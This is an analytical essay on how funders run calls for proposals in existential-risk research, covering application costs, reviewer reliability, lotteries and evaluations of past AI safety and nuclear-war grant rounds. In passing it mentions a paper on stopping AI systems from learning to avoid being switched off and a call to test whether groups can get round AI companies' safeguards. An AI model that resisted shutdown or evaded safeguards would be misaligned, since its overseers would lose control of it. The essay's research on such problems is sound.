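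The consortium was stricter in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026). It cut the number of areas to three and listed work it would not usually favour, such as general awareness campaigns, academic publishing with no plan for getting officials to use the results, and training with no route to influence. Applicants who wanted to improve monitoring of nuclear forces had to explain why more transparency would lower the risk of war rather than raise it.

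Coefficient Giving's 2026 biosecurity call was broader, with four main categories and more than two dozen example projects. These included a cheap device to count particles inside a respirator and an organisation that would regularly test whether a well-funded group could get round AI companies' safeguards. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, also from 2026, lists twelve priority areas within one subject, the risk that AI lets a small group gain lasting control over everyone else.

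In 2026, the Astralis Foundation, working with Macroscopic Ventures, invited proposals on how "middle powers" could make AI development safer. These are countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, which probably won't be the first to build the most advanced systems but have chip factories, capital, talent or diplomatic influence. The foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* sets aside about $10 million for the work.

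A call can also favour applicants who can work in a particular place. The Foresight Institute strongly prefers applicants who will work in person at its centres in San Francisco or Berlin, according to its 2026 call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. This may help researchers learn from one another, but it puts good applicants who can't travel at a disadvantage.

A call for proposals on one narrow question attracts fewer hopeless applications, and the proposals are easier to compare. But if the funder has picked the wrong question, even the best proposal is worth little. A broad call with a clear list of exclusions is a reasonable compromise. The list takes little time to write and may save many applicants from applying in vain.

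### From first form to expert review

Most of these funders ask for something short first and request details only from applicants they like. The table shows what they ask for and how long they expect to take. The 2025 Foresight terms come from Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025).

| Call | Size of grants | First application | Expected time from deadline to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
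| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity, 2026 | From small individual projects to multi-year support | At most 500 words | About seven weeks for a reply, then one to two months of investigation |
| Nuclear consortium, 2025 | $50,000–750,000 over two years | At most 1,000 words, plus a form on activities and timing | Two months |
| Nuclear consortium, 2026 | $50,000–200,000 over two years, or $200,000–1 million over three | Answers totalling at most 1,100 words, plus a similar form and team biographies | About six months or more |
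| Astralis Foundation, 2026 | Mostly $100,000–2 million | Under an hour for someone with a project in mind | Eight weeks at most |
| Foresight Institute, 2025 | $10,000 to over $300,000 | A form with project details and references | Eight to twelve weeks |
| Foresight Institute, 2026 | Typically $30,000–100,000 | A form | About three months |

A researcher whose contract ends in August can wait eight weeks after a May deadline, but probably not six months. The slower timetable suits institutes with other income.

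Funders also screen proposals differently. Every member of the nuclear consortium reads every first-round application, and outside experts may review those that pass. A member may fund a project that the others reject, much as a single enthusiastic evaluator can in the S-process. At Foresight, staff first check that a proposal fits the call. Technical advisers then assess it, and some applicants have a 15-minute interview.

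Foresight receives too many applications to give most rejected applicants feedback, so they can't tell whether their idea was weak or merely outside the call. In 2026 it gave applicants the option of letting it pass their proposal to Lightcone Commons, where other donors may consider it.

### Due diligence, awards and reports

Before paying, a funder checks that an applicant can legally receive the money, has a credible budget and won't disgrace or endanger the funder. Foresight asks for an itemised budget, a project plan, a list of directors and recent accounts. It also asks about criminal proceedings, bankruptcy and any connection with Foresight.

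In August 2022, before it had finished these checks, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent a letter of intent promising to fund a media project proposed by the Nya Dagbladet Foundation, a Swedish nonprofit. The foundation shared leaders with a small online newspaper, which FLI had initially classed as right of centre and critical of the establishment. On closer study, FLI found that the newspaper endorsed "ethnopluralism", a far-right doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. FLI rejected the proposal in November, having paid nothing.

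A Swedish website published an article about the affair in January 2023. FLI replied with *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023), which describes its procedure. Staff vetted a proposal, decided to fund it and told the applicant before carrying out further due diligence, sending a contract and paying.

FLI argued that its due diligence had worked, but not as early as it should have. The checks did stop the money, but the letter alone was enough to damage FLI's reputation, because outsiders saw a document that FLI regarded as non-binding as a sign of support. FLI also said that the newspaper's extremism had not been evident from its website or the proposal. If so, a quick look at them would not have helped, but a call to someone who follows Swedish politics probably would have.

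The brother of FLI's president had written for the newspaper without pay. FLI denied nepotism, pointing out that the proposal requested no money for him. This answers the charge that he stood to profit, but a personal connection can also make an applicant seem safer than it is, which FLI's reply doesn't address.

FLI promised to ask unfamiliar organisations for more information about their staff and history before advancing their applications, while exempting obvious cases such as major universities. This is sensible, but it creates extra work for newcomers, whom an open call should attract. A funder can limit this work by asking only finalists, as long as it finishes checking them before making any commitments.

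Carnegie's 2025 call on technology and nuclear risk ended in seven awards.

| Recipient | Award | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Control Association, with two partners | $500,000 | Safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations |
| Federation of American Scientists, with a British partner | $500,000 | Threats to mobile launchers on land and at sea |
| Princeton University | $500,000 | What new technologies can do and how they affect nuclear stability |
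| RAND Corporation, with the Atlantic Council | $500,000 | Whether new technology can strengthen deterrence without a large nuclear build-up |
| Rhode Island School of Design | $500,000 | Decisions and escalation in a nuclear crisis |
| University of Texas at Austin, with the Nuclear Threat Initiative | $390,000 | Economic and political effects of nuclear explosions in space |
| Foreign Policy Research Institute | $320,000 | Avoiding conflict in space, with commercial operators |

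Carnegie could have found most of these recipients without a public call, since several are among the best-known institutions in the field. The design school, which received as much as RAND, is a less obvious choice. The size of the awards probably favored institutions, because managing $300,000 or more takes staff and accounts. An individual could more easily use a grant from the consortium's $50,000 to $200,000 tier.

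Foresight asks grant recipients for two reports a year comparing their progress with agreed milestones, and it may pay large multi-year grants in instalments that depend on these reports. Each consortium member issues its own contract, and recipients with several funders can end up writing several reports. The members' limits on overheads, such as rent and administration, also differed in 2025. Longview allowed 10 per cent, with some exceptions, and Carnegie allowed 15 per cent. In 2026 the consortium set a common ceiling of 15 per cent and said that members funding the same project would try to reduce duplicate reporting.

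### What applicants spend

The cost to applicants is the number of applications multiplied by the hours each takes and the value of an hour. Scott Alexander's 2025 ACX Grants round made 42 awards from 654 applications. Few of the awards concern existential risk, but the round is a useful example because he published most of the amounts. The 39 grants that Astral Codex Ten lists with amounts total about $1.65 million, an average of $42,000.

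Nobody recorded how long the applications took. The table compares a single long application with a two-hour first form followed by full proposals from 100 finalists, with applicants' time valued at an assumed $50 an hour.

| Process | Total hours | Cost to applicants | Share of the money awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone spends 10 hours | 6,540 | $327,000 | 20% |
| Everyone spends 30 hours | 19,620 | $981,000 | 60% |
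| Two-hour form, then 10 hours from each finalist | 2,308 | $115,400 | 7% |
| Two-hour form, then 30 hours from each finalist | 4,308 | $215,400 | 13% |

On these assumptions, a short first stage saves applicants between two-thirds and four-fifths of their time. It also saves reviewers' time. If five people each spend 20 minutes on an application, they need 1,090 hours in total for all 654 but only 167 for the 100 finalists.

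Applicants may not behave as assumed in the table. With a 6.4 per cent chance of winning $42,000, an application is worth about $2,700 to someone who cares only about the money. That person could justify 54 hours of work at $50 an hour, and might spend much of that time polishing a 500-word form. If every applicant worked 54 hours, their time would be worth about as much as the round paid out.

### A model of wasted effort

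Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, use the economics of contests to work out how far this can go. In their model, each researcher has a project of scientific value v. Writing a proposal uses up research time, and stronger proposals take longer, but a good idea is easier to present well than a poor one. A researcher who wins also gains a private reward v₀, such as prestige or promotion. A share k of the writing time is useful in itself, because writing sharpens the idea. The researcher chooses how strong to make the proposal by maximising

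(v₀ + v) × chance of funding − (1 − k) × cost of writing

In the simplest case, reviewers judge perfectly and researchers care only about the science, so v₀ is zero. To win funding, researchers must write proposals strong enough that nobody with a weaker project would find it worthwhile to match them. For the weakest funded project, the effort wasted on the proposal is as large as the project's value. Researchers with better projects waste somewhat less effort because those projects are easier to write up.

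Gross and Bergstrom illustrate the model with project values between 0.25 and 1, most of them low, and assume that a third of the effort spent writing proposals is useful. With perfect reviewers, those assumptions give the following averages for each funded project.

| How the funder chooses | Scientific value | Wasted effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds the best 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
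| Funds the best 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Funds the best 6.4%, the ACX rate | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Draws lots among the best 45% and funds 15% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

As funding gets scarcer, the winning projects improve, but the effort wasted on writing proposals grows faster. If the funder supports only one project out of a very large number, the net gain falls to zero. A lottery avoids this because researchers compete only to get into the draw. They put less effort into proposals in proportion to their lower chances of winning, so the waste per funded project stays the same however few projects win. However, the average quality of the winners is lower with a lottery.

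Imperfect reviewers help when money is scarce, because researchers gain little from polishing a proposal if reviewers can't tell an excellent one from a very good one. Private rewards, such as promotion, push researchers to put more work into their proposals, but when they all do so, the funder still chooses the same projects. If this pressure is strong enough and grants are few enough, the competition can leave science worse off than if it had never taken place.

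The numbers are illustrative, and the model describes competitions that have run long enough for applicants to learn the odds, whereas many calls on existential risk are new. But two real cases support its central claim that the size and number of awards determine how much effort applicants make, regardless of the application format. In 2012, two divisions of the US National Science Foundation moved to a two-stage process, partly to reduce applicants' workload. The total workload hardly fell, and the divisions later abandoned the process. Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application in 2014, and researchers spent more time on it than before.

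The savings from a short first stage are therefore less certain than the ACX example suggests. They would disappear if each of the 100 finalists spent 52 hours on a full proposal instead of 10, or if the easier form attracted about 2,800 applicants. The funder can still prevent some wasted effort by publishing the expected success rate, so that people with little chance don't apply.

### Do review scores carry information?

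The best evidence that reviewers can pick out better proposals comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the review scores of more than 130,000 grants awarded from 1980 to 2008 with the publications, citations and patents that followed. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications. These differences remained after Li and Agha controlled for each researcher's publication record, career stage, previous grants and institution, so reviewers had learned something from the proposals that was not on a CV.

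*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* re-examined the same data for the 102,740 grants in the top fifth of scores, where the decisions are hardest. The scores explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in output. Grants in the top two percentiles clearly earned more citations than the rest, but below that the scores did little to predict which grants would do well.

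Both findings can be true, because citations vary so much from one grant to the next that a score can predict the average of thousands of grants and still be nearly useless for choosing between two. A 15 per cent difference is valuable to the NIH, but a small funder that makes a dozen grants will hardly notice it among the differences between projects that are due to luck.

Reviewers also disagree about individual proposals. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH process with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real applications. The result depended more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, put agreement between individual reviewers at 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Discussion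 raised agreement within a panel to 0.67, but agreement between panels was slightly below zero.

Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, explains that reviewers disagreed partly because they had no shared way of turning criticisms into scores. Each reviewer was consistent, but two who found the same number of weaknesses could give very different scores. The experiment was also a hard test because the NIH had eventually funded every application, some only after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The reviewers therefore never had a chance to agree that a proposal was bad.

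Reviewers are much better at identifying weak applications than at picking the best. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82 per cent of the applications whose scores would not have earned funding, but on only 33–35 per cent of those whose scores would have. Greater expertise made no difference.

The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Average reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications themselves, ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers usually regard as good. Only 3 per cent of the disagreement came from reviewers who were always harsh or always lenient, so replacing them would change little. Specialists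 whom funders had picked for their knowledge of a topic disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to help only a little.

More reviewers help too. If one reviewer's score has reliability r, the average of n independent scores has reliability

n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

An earlier Norwegian study found an r of 0.29. Three reviewers would raise that to 0.55, five to 0.67 and eight to 0.77. Snell's *Menage a Quoi?* (2015) repeatedly resampled real reviews from a Canadian fellowship competition and reached a similar conclusion. It found that five reviewers were a practical optimum, because using fewer left too much to chance and adding more increased the cost for little gain.

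Most studies of outcomes lack results for rejected projects, because funders can follow only the projects they paid for. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, avoids this problem by using 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. Many later appeared elsewhere, so Wang could count their citations. Wang then examined which of the rejected papers would have been accepted under different rules if the conference had taken 10 per cent more.

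Choosing papers by average reviewer score worked best. The papers it selected ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer (95 per cent interval 4.35 to 11.09), which did about as well as papers drawn at random. This is some evidence against "golden tickets", which let one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. It also raises doubts about the S-process and Lightcone Commons, where a single supporter can be enough to get a proposal funded.

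The test is inconclusive because Wang inferred enthusiasm from scores. A reviewer with only one golden ticket would presumably save it for a proposal they felt strongly about, and that choice may be more informative than a high score. Citations are also an imperfect measure of value because they reflect academic attention. A plan to keep a crisis hotline working could be very valuable even if no one ever cited it.

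### Drawing lots

If reviewers can recognise weak proposals but struggle to rank good ones, a funder can ask them only to remove the weak ones, then choose among the rest by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council adopted this kind of partial lottery in 2013, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*. The Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy have since tried it.

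The British Academy began using a lottery in 2022 to award its small grants for the humanities and social sciences. Before that, researchers of Asian or British Asian heritage submitted 13 per cent of applications and won 11 per cent of awards. Under the lottery, they submitted 19 per cent and won 17 per cent. Both shares rose by six percentage points, so the lottery seems to have affected who applied more than applicants' chances of winning. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards of up to £10,000 from more than 1,200 applications.

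Women won about one in six awards before the Volkswagen Foundation introduced its lottery and one in four afterwards, which matched their share of applicants. The foundation suggests that less experienced jurors tended to follow senior colleagues in the final discussion. Both funders compared results before and after the change, so other causes may have contributed.

A German foundation for higher education moved the lottery to the start of the process. Applicants to its Freiraum programme wrote at most 1,500 characters, and staff checked that they were eligible. The foundation then drew 500 by lot to write full proposals for review, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'*. Applicants have no reason to polish the first form, because a better one has no better chance in the draw. *Lottery before peer review is associated with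 increased female representation* (2025) uses three years of data and estimates that total costs were 68 per cent lower than with ordinary one-stage review. About half of the applicants preferred the new method.

These trials measured costs, applicants' attitudes and who won, but not whether the winners did better research, which matters most to funders. The strongest hint comes from the American stimulus of 2009, which let an NIH institute fund 165 grants that had scored below its usual cutoff. Wang reports that their citation impact per million dollars was not clearly lower than that of 458 grants above the cutoff. If projects just below the cutoff are about as good as those just above it, choosing by lottery near the cutoff loses little.

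Drawing lots among proposals of widely varying quality is harder to defend. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that when every proposal above a minimum standard has the same chance, a weak proposal can win while a clearly stronger one loses. A better design is to fund the clearly strongest proposals, reject the clearly weakest and draw lots only among those that reviewers can't reliably tell apart.

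### When reviewers and applicants know each other

Much of this evidence comes from funders that handle thousands of applications and can find reviewers who don't know the applicants. In existential-risk research, the people able to judge a proposal have often worked with its author, competed with them for a grant or shared an office. In 2025, ACX Grants funded two of its own evaluators. Alexander disclosed both conflicts and brought in an outside funder to help pay for those grants. He turned down some applications because the conflicts were too complicated.

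Personal knowledge of an applicant can improve a decision, because someone who has worked with them knows whether they finish what they start, which an application form doesn't show. But it also makes reviewers' mistakes more alike. If five reviewers err independently, averaging their scores cuts the variance of the error to a fifth of a single reviewer's. If half of that variance comes from beliefs they all share, averaging cuts it only to three-fifths, and adding more reviewers from the same circle can't bring it below half. One competent outside reviewer may therefore be worth more than several additional insiders.

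Insiders can also agree for the wrong reasons. Like the NIH panels, a panel of friends may reach a firm consensus that differs widely from what another panel would have decided. Reviewers can reduce this risk by scoring proposals alone, against written criteria, before they discuss them. Hiding applicants' names would help less, because a specialist will often recognise the project anyway.

The Volkswagen Foundation's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* describes another way to find reviewers, in which applicants to one of its humanities programmes have reviewed each other's proposals since 2024. A small field could copy this cheaply because the applicants include many of its experts. But they compete for the same money, and with thirty applicants and five grants, a reviewer can noticeably improve their own chances by marking down one strong competitor. A funder would therefore need to compare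 the applicants' scores with those of a few outside reviewers.

Wasted effort also matters more in a small field. The people who write losing proposals are largely the people the funder hopes will do the work, so the time they spend on applications leaves them less time for research. This favours short initial forms and shared applications.

A lottery saves less effort in a call with 40 applicants than in one with 1,200. In biosecurity, reviewers would also have to veto any dangerous projects before the draw.

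## Do requests for proposals produce useful research?

Choosing the best applicants achieves little if they then do what they would have done anyway. A funder can judge the results of a call in four ways:

- Output is what recipients produce, such as papers, software or a working prototype.
- Use is what other people do with it. A regulator might adopt a safety test, or another laboratory might build on a data set.
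- Retention is the share of recipients who still work on the subject some years later.
- Counterfactual change is what the call itself caused.

Funders pay for change that would not have happened without their grants, but they can't observe it directly, so many count papers instead. The Future of Life Institute reported in its *2016 Annual Report* (2017) that recipients of its first AI safety grants had published 43 peer-reviewed papers. But the 43 publications listed in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* include a technical report from 2013, two years before the call for proposals, and a study listed as a working paper.

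Even a more careful count of papers would be a weak measure of the grants' usefulness. Dividing the $6.5 million in grants by 43 papers gives about $151,000 a paper, but the count covers little more than the first year of projects that could last three years. It also treats a paper that starts a new line of research the same as one that nobody reads, and it leaves out other results, such as a better respirator. Recipients would also have written some papers without the grants.

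### How much money changes a researcher's subject?

Many calls aim to bring people into a neglected subject. Kyle Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how much this costs, using targeted calls from the NIH. According to the American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, he used grant data from 2002 to 2009 and compared the wording of scientists' earlier abstracts with the research objectives in each call, treating more shared terms as a smaller change of subject. He then estimated how much extra money it took to get scientists to apply for work further from their own, allowing for the competition they faced.

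Scientists were much more likely to respond to calls close to their existing work, according to the American Economic Association's summary. The 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that changing a scientist's direction by one standard deviation took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers describes a change of that size as qualitatively small. At $1 million each, a funder with $5 million a year could get five scientists to change direction slightly.

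Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. He reports in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) that winners published more than losers and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. The published version of the study adds that targeted calls may still be worth their extra cost, because they attract more productive scientists.

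The $1 million figure probably overstates what a small funder in AI safety would need to pay. A biomedical scientist who changes subject may need new equipment, staff and samples, and can usually apply for ordinary NIH grants instead. A doctoral student in computer science can change subject with a laptop and a willing supervisor. Shared vocabulary is also a rough measure of how similar two subjects are. But the pattern probably holds outside biomedicine, so a funder offering modest grants should expect applications mainly from people already working on related subjects, including some who have only retitled an existing project.

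### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

A funder can learn what effect a grant has by comparing applicants who barely won with those who barely lost. Suppose an agency ranks ten firms and has money for four. The fourth and fifth firms are probably much alike, but only the fourth gets a grant. If firms just above the cutoff do much better than those just below it across hundreds of such competitions, the grants are the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

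Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms. Firms compete for a first award, usually about $150,000, and winners can apply nine months later for $1 million more, according to the NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. The working version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), found that an award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent. Awards also had large positive effects on patents and revenue.

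The effects were stronger for firms that were short of money. Howell thinks it unlikely that investors simply treated the award as a mark of quality. Santoleri and colleagues tested this directly in *The effects of R&D grants*, using a European scheme that gave some firms a quality stamp but no money. Those firms did not improve, while firms that received grants did.

This is somewhat encouraging for a small funder, since many of its own grants are also about $150,000. However, *Financing Innovation* covers one department's grants to companies, and venture capital is a poor measure of success for research on preventing nuclear war. The method also estimates the effect only for firms near the cutoff. Results vary between programmes as well. *The causal effects of R&D grants* notes that an earlier study with a similar design, in a limited geographical area, found no effect.

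### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI safety round

The best-documented request for proposals in existential-risk research is the first one from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). *AI grant results* (Tegmark 2015) reports that about 300 applicants requested about $100 million in total, and that reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. FLI then chose 37 teams and planned to give them about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*, though its website now lists 34 grants. About one applicant in eight won, and the planned awards came to about 7 per cent of the money requested.

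Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) contributed $1.186 million to the Future of Life Institute's request for proposals and examined the results after a year and a half. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) sorts many of the projects by how promising they looked and whether they depended on the request.

| Open Philanthropy's judgement | Projects |
|---|---|
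| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 |
| Promising, and unlikely to have happened without the call | 9 |
| Policy and strategy work, at least some of which might have happened anyway | 6 |
| Work by people in effective altruism who might well have done something similar anyway | 8 |
| Rationality training and a related summer school, likely to be valuable | 2 |

If these groups don't overlap, they cover 29 of the 37 projects. Thirteen projects, about a third, were in the two most promising groups. This is a respectable result for a new field, but Open Philanthropy had low confidence in its judgements because it had not examined the projects in depth. It had also helped to pay for and run the programme, and FLI's staff reviewed its assessment before publication.

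Open Philanthropy also tried to work out what its own contribution had achieved. About eight projects had been below the funding line before it contributed. Their first-year reports suggested that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. But FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting other grants. The $1.186 million contribution comes to about $148,000 per project, but the cost per extra project would be higher if some would have gone ahead without it.

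Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that mentioned AI safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway, which fits what Myers found at the NIH. Many of the projects had about $60,000 a year, less than the expected cost of one graduate student and a small fraction of the extra $1 million in Myers's estimate. Grants of that size can support researchers who already want to change subject, but are unlikely to persuade others to do so.

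The papers are a mixed group. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies how a machine can learn what a person wants while helping them, and *Safely Interruptible Agents* studies how to stop an AI system from learning to avoid being switched off. Later researchers have built on both. Other papers cover general statistical methods. These might make AI more reliable, or they might have appeared unchanged without FLI, and their titles and citation counts aren't enough to tell which.

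A few recipients' careers are easy to follow. Paul Christiano, who proposed to study AI systems that act as a human operator would have chosen, became a pioneer of training AI with human feedback. Katja Grace got $49,310 for a year's work at AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). Three years later, Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts $100,000. Both were already interested in the subject when they applied, so their careers are better evidence that FLI chose well than that its money changed what they did. Looking only at well-known names also leaves out recipients who moved on to other work.

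The call may have had effects beyond its grants. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the recipients, persuaded the US National Science Foundation to include similar language in one of its own calls. If that brought new people into AI safety, it could matter more than many of the papers. But the official who approached Russell did so partly because of an open letter FLI had published before the call, so the call was at most partly responsible.

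### The 2022 nuclear war round

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered $3 million for research on the effects of nuclear war but excluded work on reducing those effects, according to its *Nuclear War Research*. Full proposals were due by February 2023, and projects could last three years. The ten funded projects model the spread of urban fires, the path of smoke, damage to the ozone layer and crop losses. One is building open software that lets researchers share lists of possible targets and design war scenarios. A University of Exeter team received $272,000 to simulate three kinds of nuclear conflict with a British climate model, according to FLI's *StratospHeric aerosol Impacts under Various nuclEaR conflict scenarios (SHIVER)*.

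Several recipients proposed to extend their own work. One team had recently estimated that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. It wanted to repeat the analysis with several climate and crop models instead of one of each. This is useful because policymakers should trust an estimate more if different models agree. However, the grant probably had more effect on how much research the team did than on which topic it studied.

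Research on the subjects in the call has begun to appear. Shi, Montes and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, estimate that annual maize production could fall by 7 per cent after a small regional war and by 80 per cent after a global one, with recovery taking 7 to 12 years. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. A paper on one of the call's subjects was not necessarily funded through it, so neither paper should count as an FLI result unless it acknowledges FLI's support.

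The skin cancer study reuses climate simulations from earlier papers, which shows how research can be useful to other researchers. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* credits several earlier studies, funded by philanthropists, with reviving scientific interest in nuclear winter by supplying data that others could use. A funder assessing the results of the 2022 round should therefore ask who has used the projects' data and software, as well as how many papers the recipients wrote.

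Governments have some interest in the subject. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews the research for American policymakers, identifies the main uncertainties and recommends further studies. According to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the report divides the problem into stages, including how a country might use its weapons, which fires would follow, how smoke would rise and what would happen to the climate and ecosystems. FLI's projects cover all of these stages, which suggests that FLI asked sensible questions but doesn't show that the grants have changed any government's plans. It is too early to judge the research, because FLI still lists the programme as "funds allocated", whereas it lists the 2015 round as completed.

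### Grading the Long-Term Future Fund's grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere checked what had happened to grants from two of the fund's rounds at least two years later. He briefly searched Google and two discussion sites for each recipient, then graded each grant's outcome against what he thought the fund could have expected. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

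| Sempere's grade | Amount | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | $178,500 | 6 | 26% |
| Met expectations | $147,250 | 5 | 22% |
| Fell short of hopes | $80,000 | 3 | 13% |
| Failed | $110,000 | 3 | 13% |
| Too little information to judge | $287,900 | 6 | 26% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, met or exceeded expectations. Another six were unclear, so the true share could be anywhere from 48 to 74 per cent, or from 41 to 76 per cent by value. Sempere followed up some of the unclear cases and learned that the recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so counting them all as failures would be unfair.

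The grades also depend on how much the fund expected, so a risky project can meet expectations by failing in an instructive way, while a safe one has to deliver what it promised. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $39,000 and exceeded expectations. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. But nobody knew how many viewers became researchers or donors. Miles also had income from supporters, so he might have made some of the videos without the grant.

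Sempere found that recipients with experience of the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. This may be a good reason to favour experienced applicants, but they are also more likely to succeed without help. A fund could therefore raise its success rate by backing them while reducing the difference its money makes.

Sempere kept most of the individual assessments private, partly because a mistaken public grade could harm someone who had taken a reasonable risk. He shared them with some of the fund's managers, and a few found them at least somewhat useful. A small review like this can improve a funder's decisions even if outsiders see only the totals.

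### How far do judges agree about past grants?

Grades are more useful if different judges would give similar ones. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six people with some knowledge of AI safety to compare the value of nine grants worth about $4 million in total. The participants were asked to estimate each grant's counterfactual effect with hindsight and to give ranges they were 90 per cent sure of.

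The judges first used two methods. In one, they compared grants in pairs. In the other, they compared similar grants with each other and then measured each group against a common standard, such as a year of Christiano's work. A judge's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap in 19 of 45 cases, so many of the judges' numbers depended heavily on how Sempere had asked the question.

Before discussing the grants, one judge assigned 71 per cent of their total value to one grant, $429,770 for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI. After an hour's discussion, the judges' ranges for each grant mostly overlapped. On a scale where 100 was roughly the value of all nine grants together, the ranges for the Oxford grant included 48 to 90, −16 to 54 and 0.1 to 1,000. These overlap, but the last is so wide that almost any estimate would overlap with it, and the negative figure means that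 one judge thought the grant might have done harm.

Sempere treats the judges' agreement as weak evidence of accuracy. They may have learned from one another or deferred to whoever sounded most confident. They were also his friends or colleagues and had read the same briefing, parts of which some of them found subjective. He suggests asking a separate group to repeat the exercise, which is sensible because reviewers on an NIH panel often agree with each other but disagree with other panels.

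A more detailed model didn't give a precise answer either. Sempere estimated the Oxford group's effect by multiplying the chances that advanced AI would arrive before 2030, that a company in Britain would build it, and that the group's work would make the outcome safer. He got a 0.08 per cent reduction in existential risk, although the inputs he lists multiply to 0.16 per cent. When he replaced single numbers with ranges, the estimate rose to 0.52 per cent. Such a model does let critics see which assumption to dispute.

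The whole experiment took an estimated 20 to 40 hours, or about three to five hours per grant. A funder with 30 grants a year could spare that time, and would get a rough idea of which grants had been most valuable and a list of those worth investigating further.

Judging whether research is useful also requires considering the harm it could do. In 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks, or standard tests, that measure how well AI agents perform real-world tasks. The staff who launched the call accepted that better tests might speed up AI development, but thought the benefits were larger. The pseudonymous critic defun (2024) objected in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that at least two grants, including one of $1,045,620 to Princeton University, had gone to professors who were developing such agents. If the critic is right about the danger, a grant could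 produce a widely used benchmark and still make the world less safe.

### A near-miss study that small funders could afford

Recipients of grants from AI and nuclear calls produced research, some of it good, and only a minority of the graded grants were clearly disappointing. The evidence on what the money changed is much weaker, because nobody followed a comparison group of similar applicants who were rejected. Open Philanthropy's sorting of the 2015 projects is the most useful attempt to estimate this, but it relies on guesses about what each team would have done without the grant.

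The simplest way for a funder to measure what its grants achieve is to run a partial lottery among the borderline proposals and compare the winners and losers over the next three years. Because the lottery selects the winners at random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance is probably due to the grants.

The main outcome could be whether a person spends at least half their working time on the call's subject after three years. Independent judges could also score each person's best piece of work without knowing who had won a grant. A count of papers would be a useful check but shouldn't be the main outcome.

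The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the share of losers who reach the outcome and p₂ the share of winners. The 7.85 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one where none exists.

| Losers who reach the outcome | Winners who reach the outcome | People needed in each group |
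|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% (the effect in Howell's working paper) | 237 |
| 40% | 50% | 385 |
| 40% | 60% | 95 |
| 40% | 70% | 40 |

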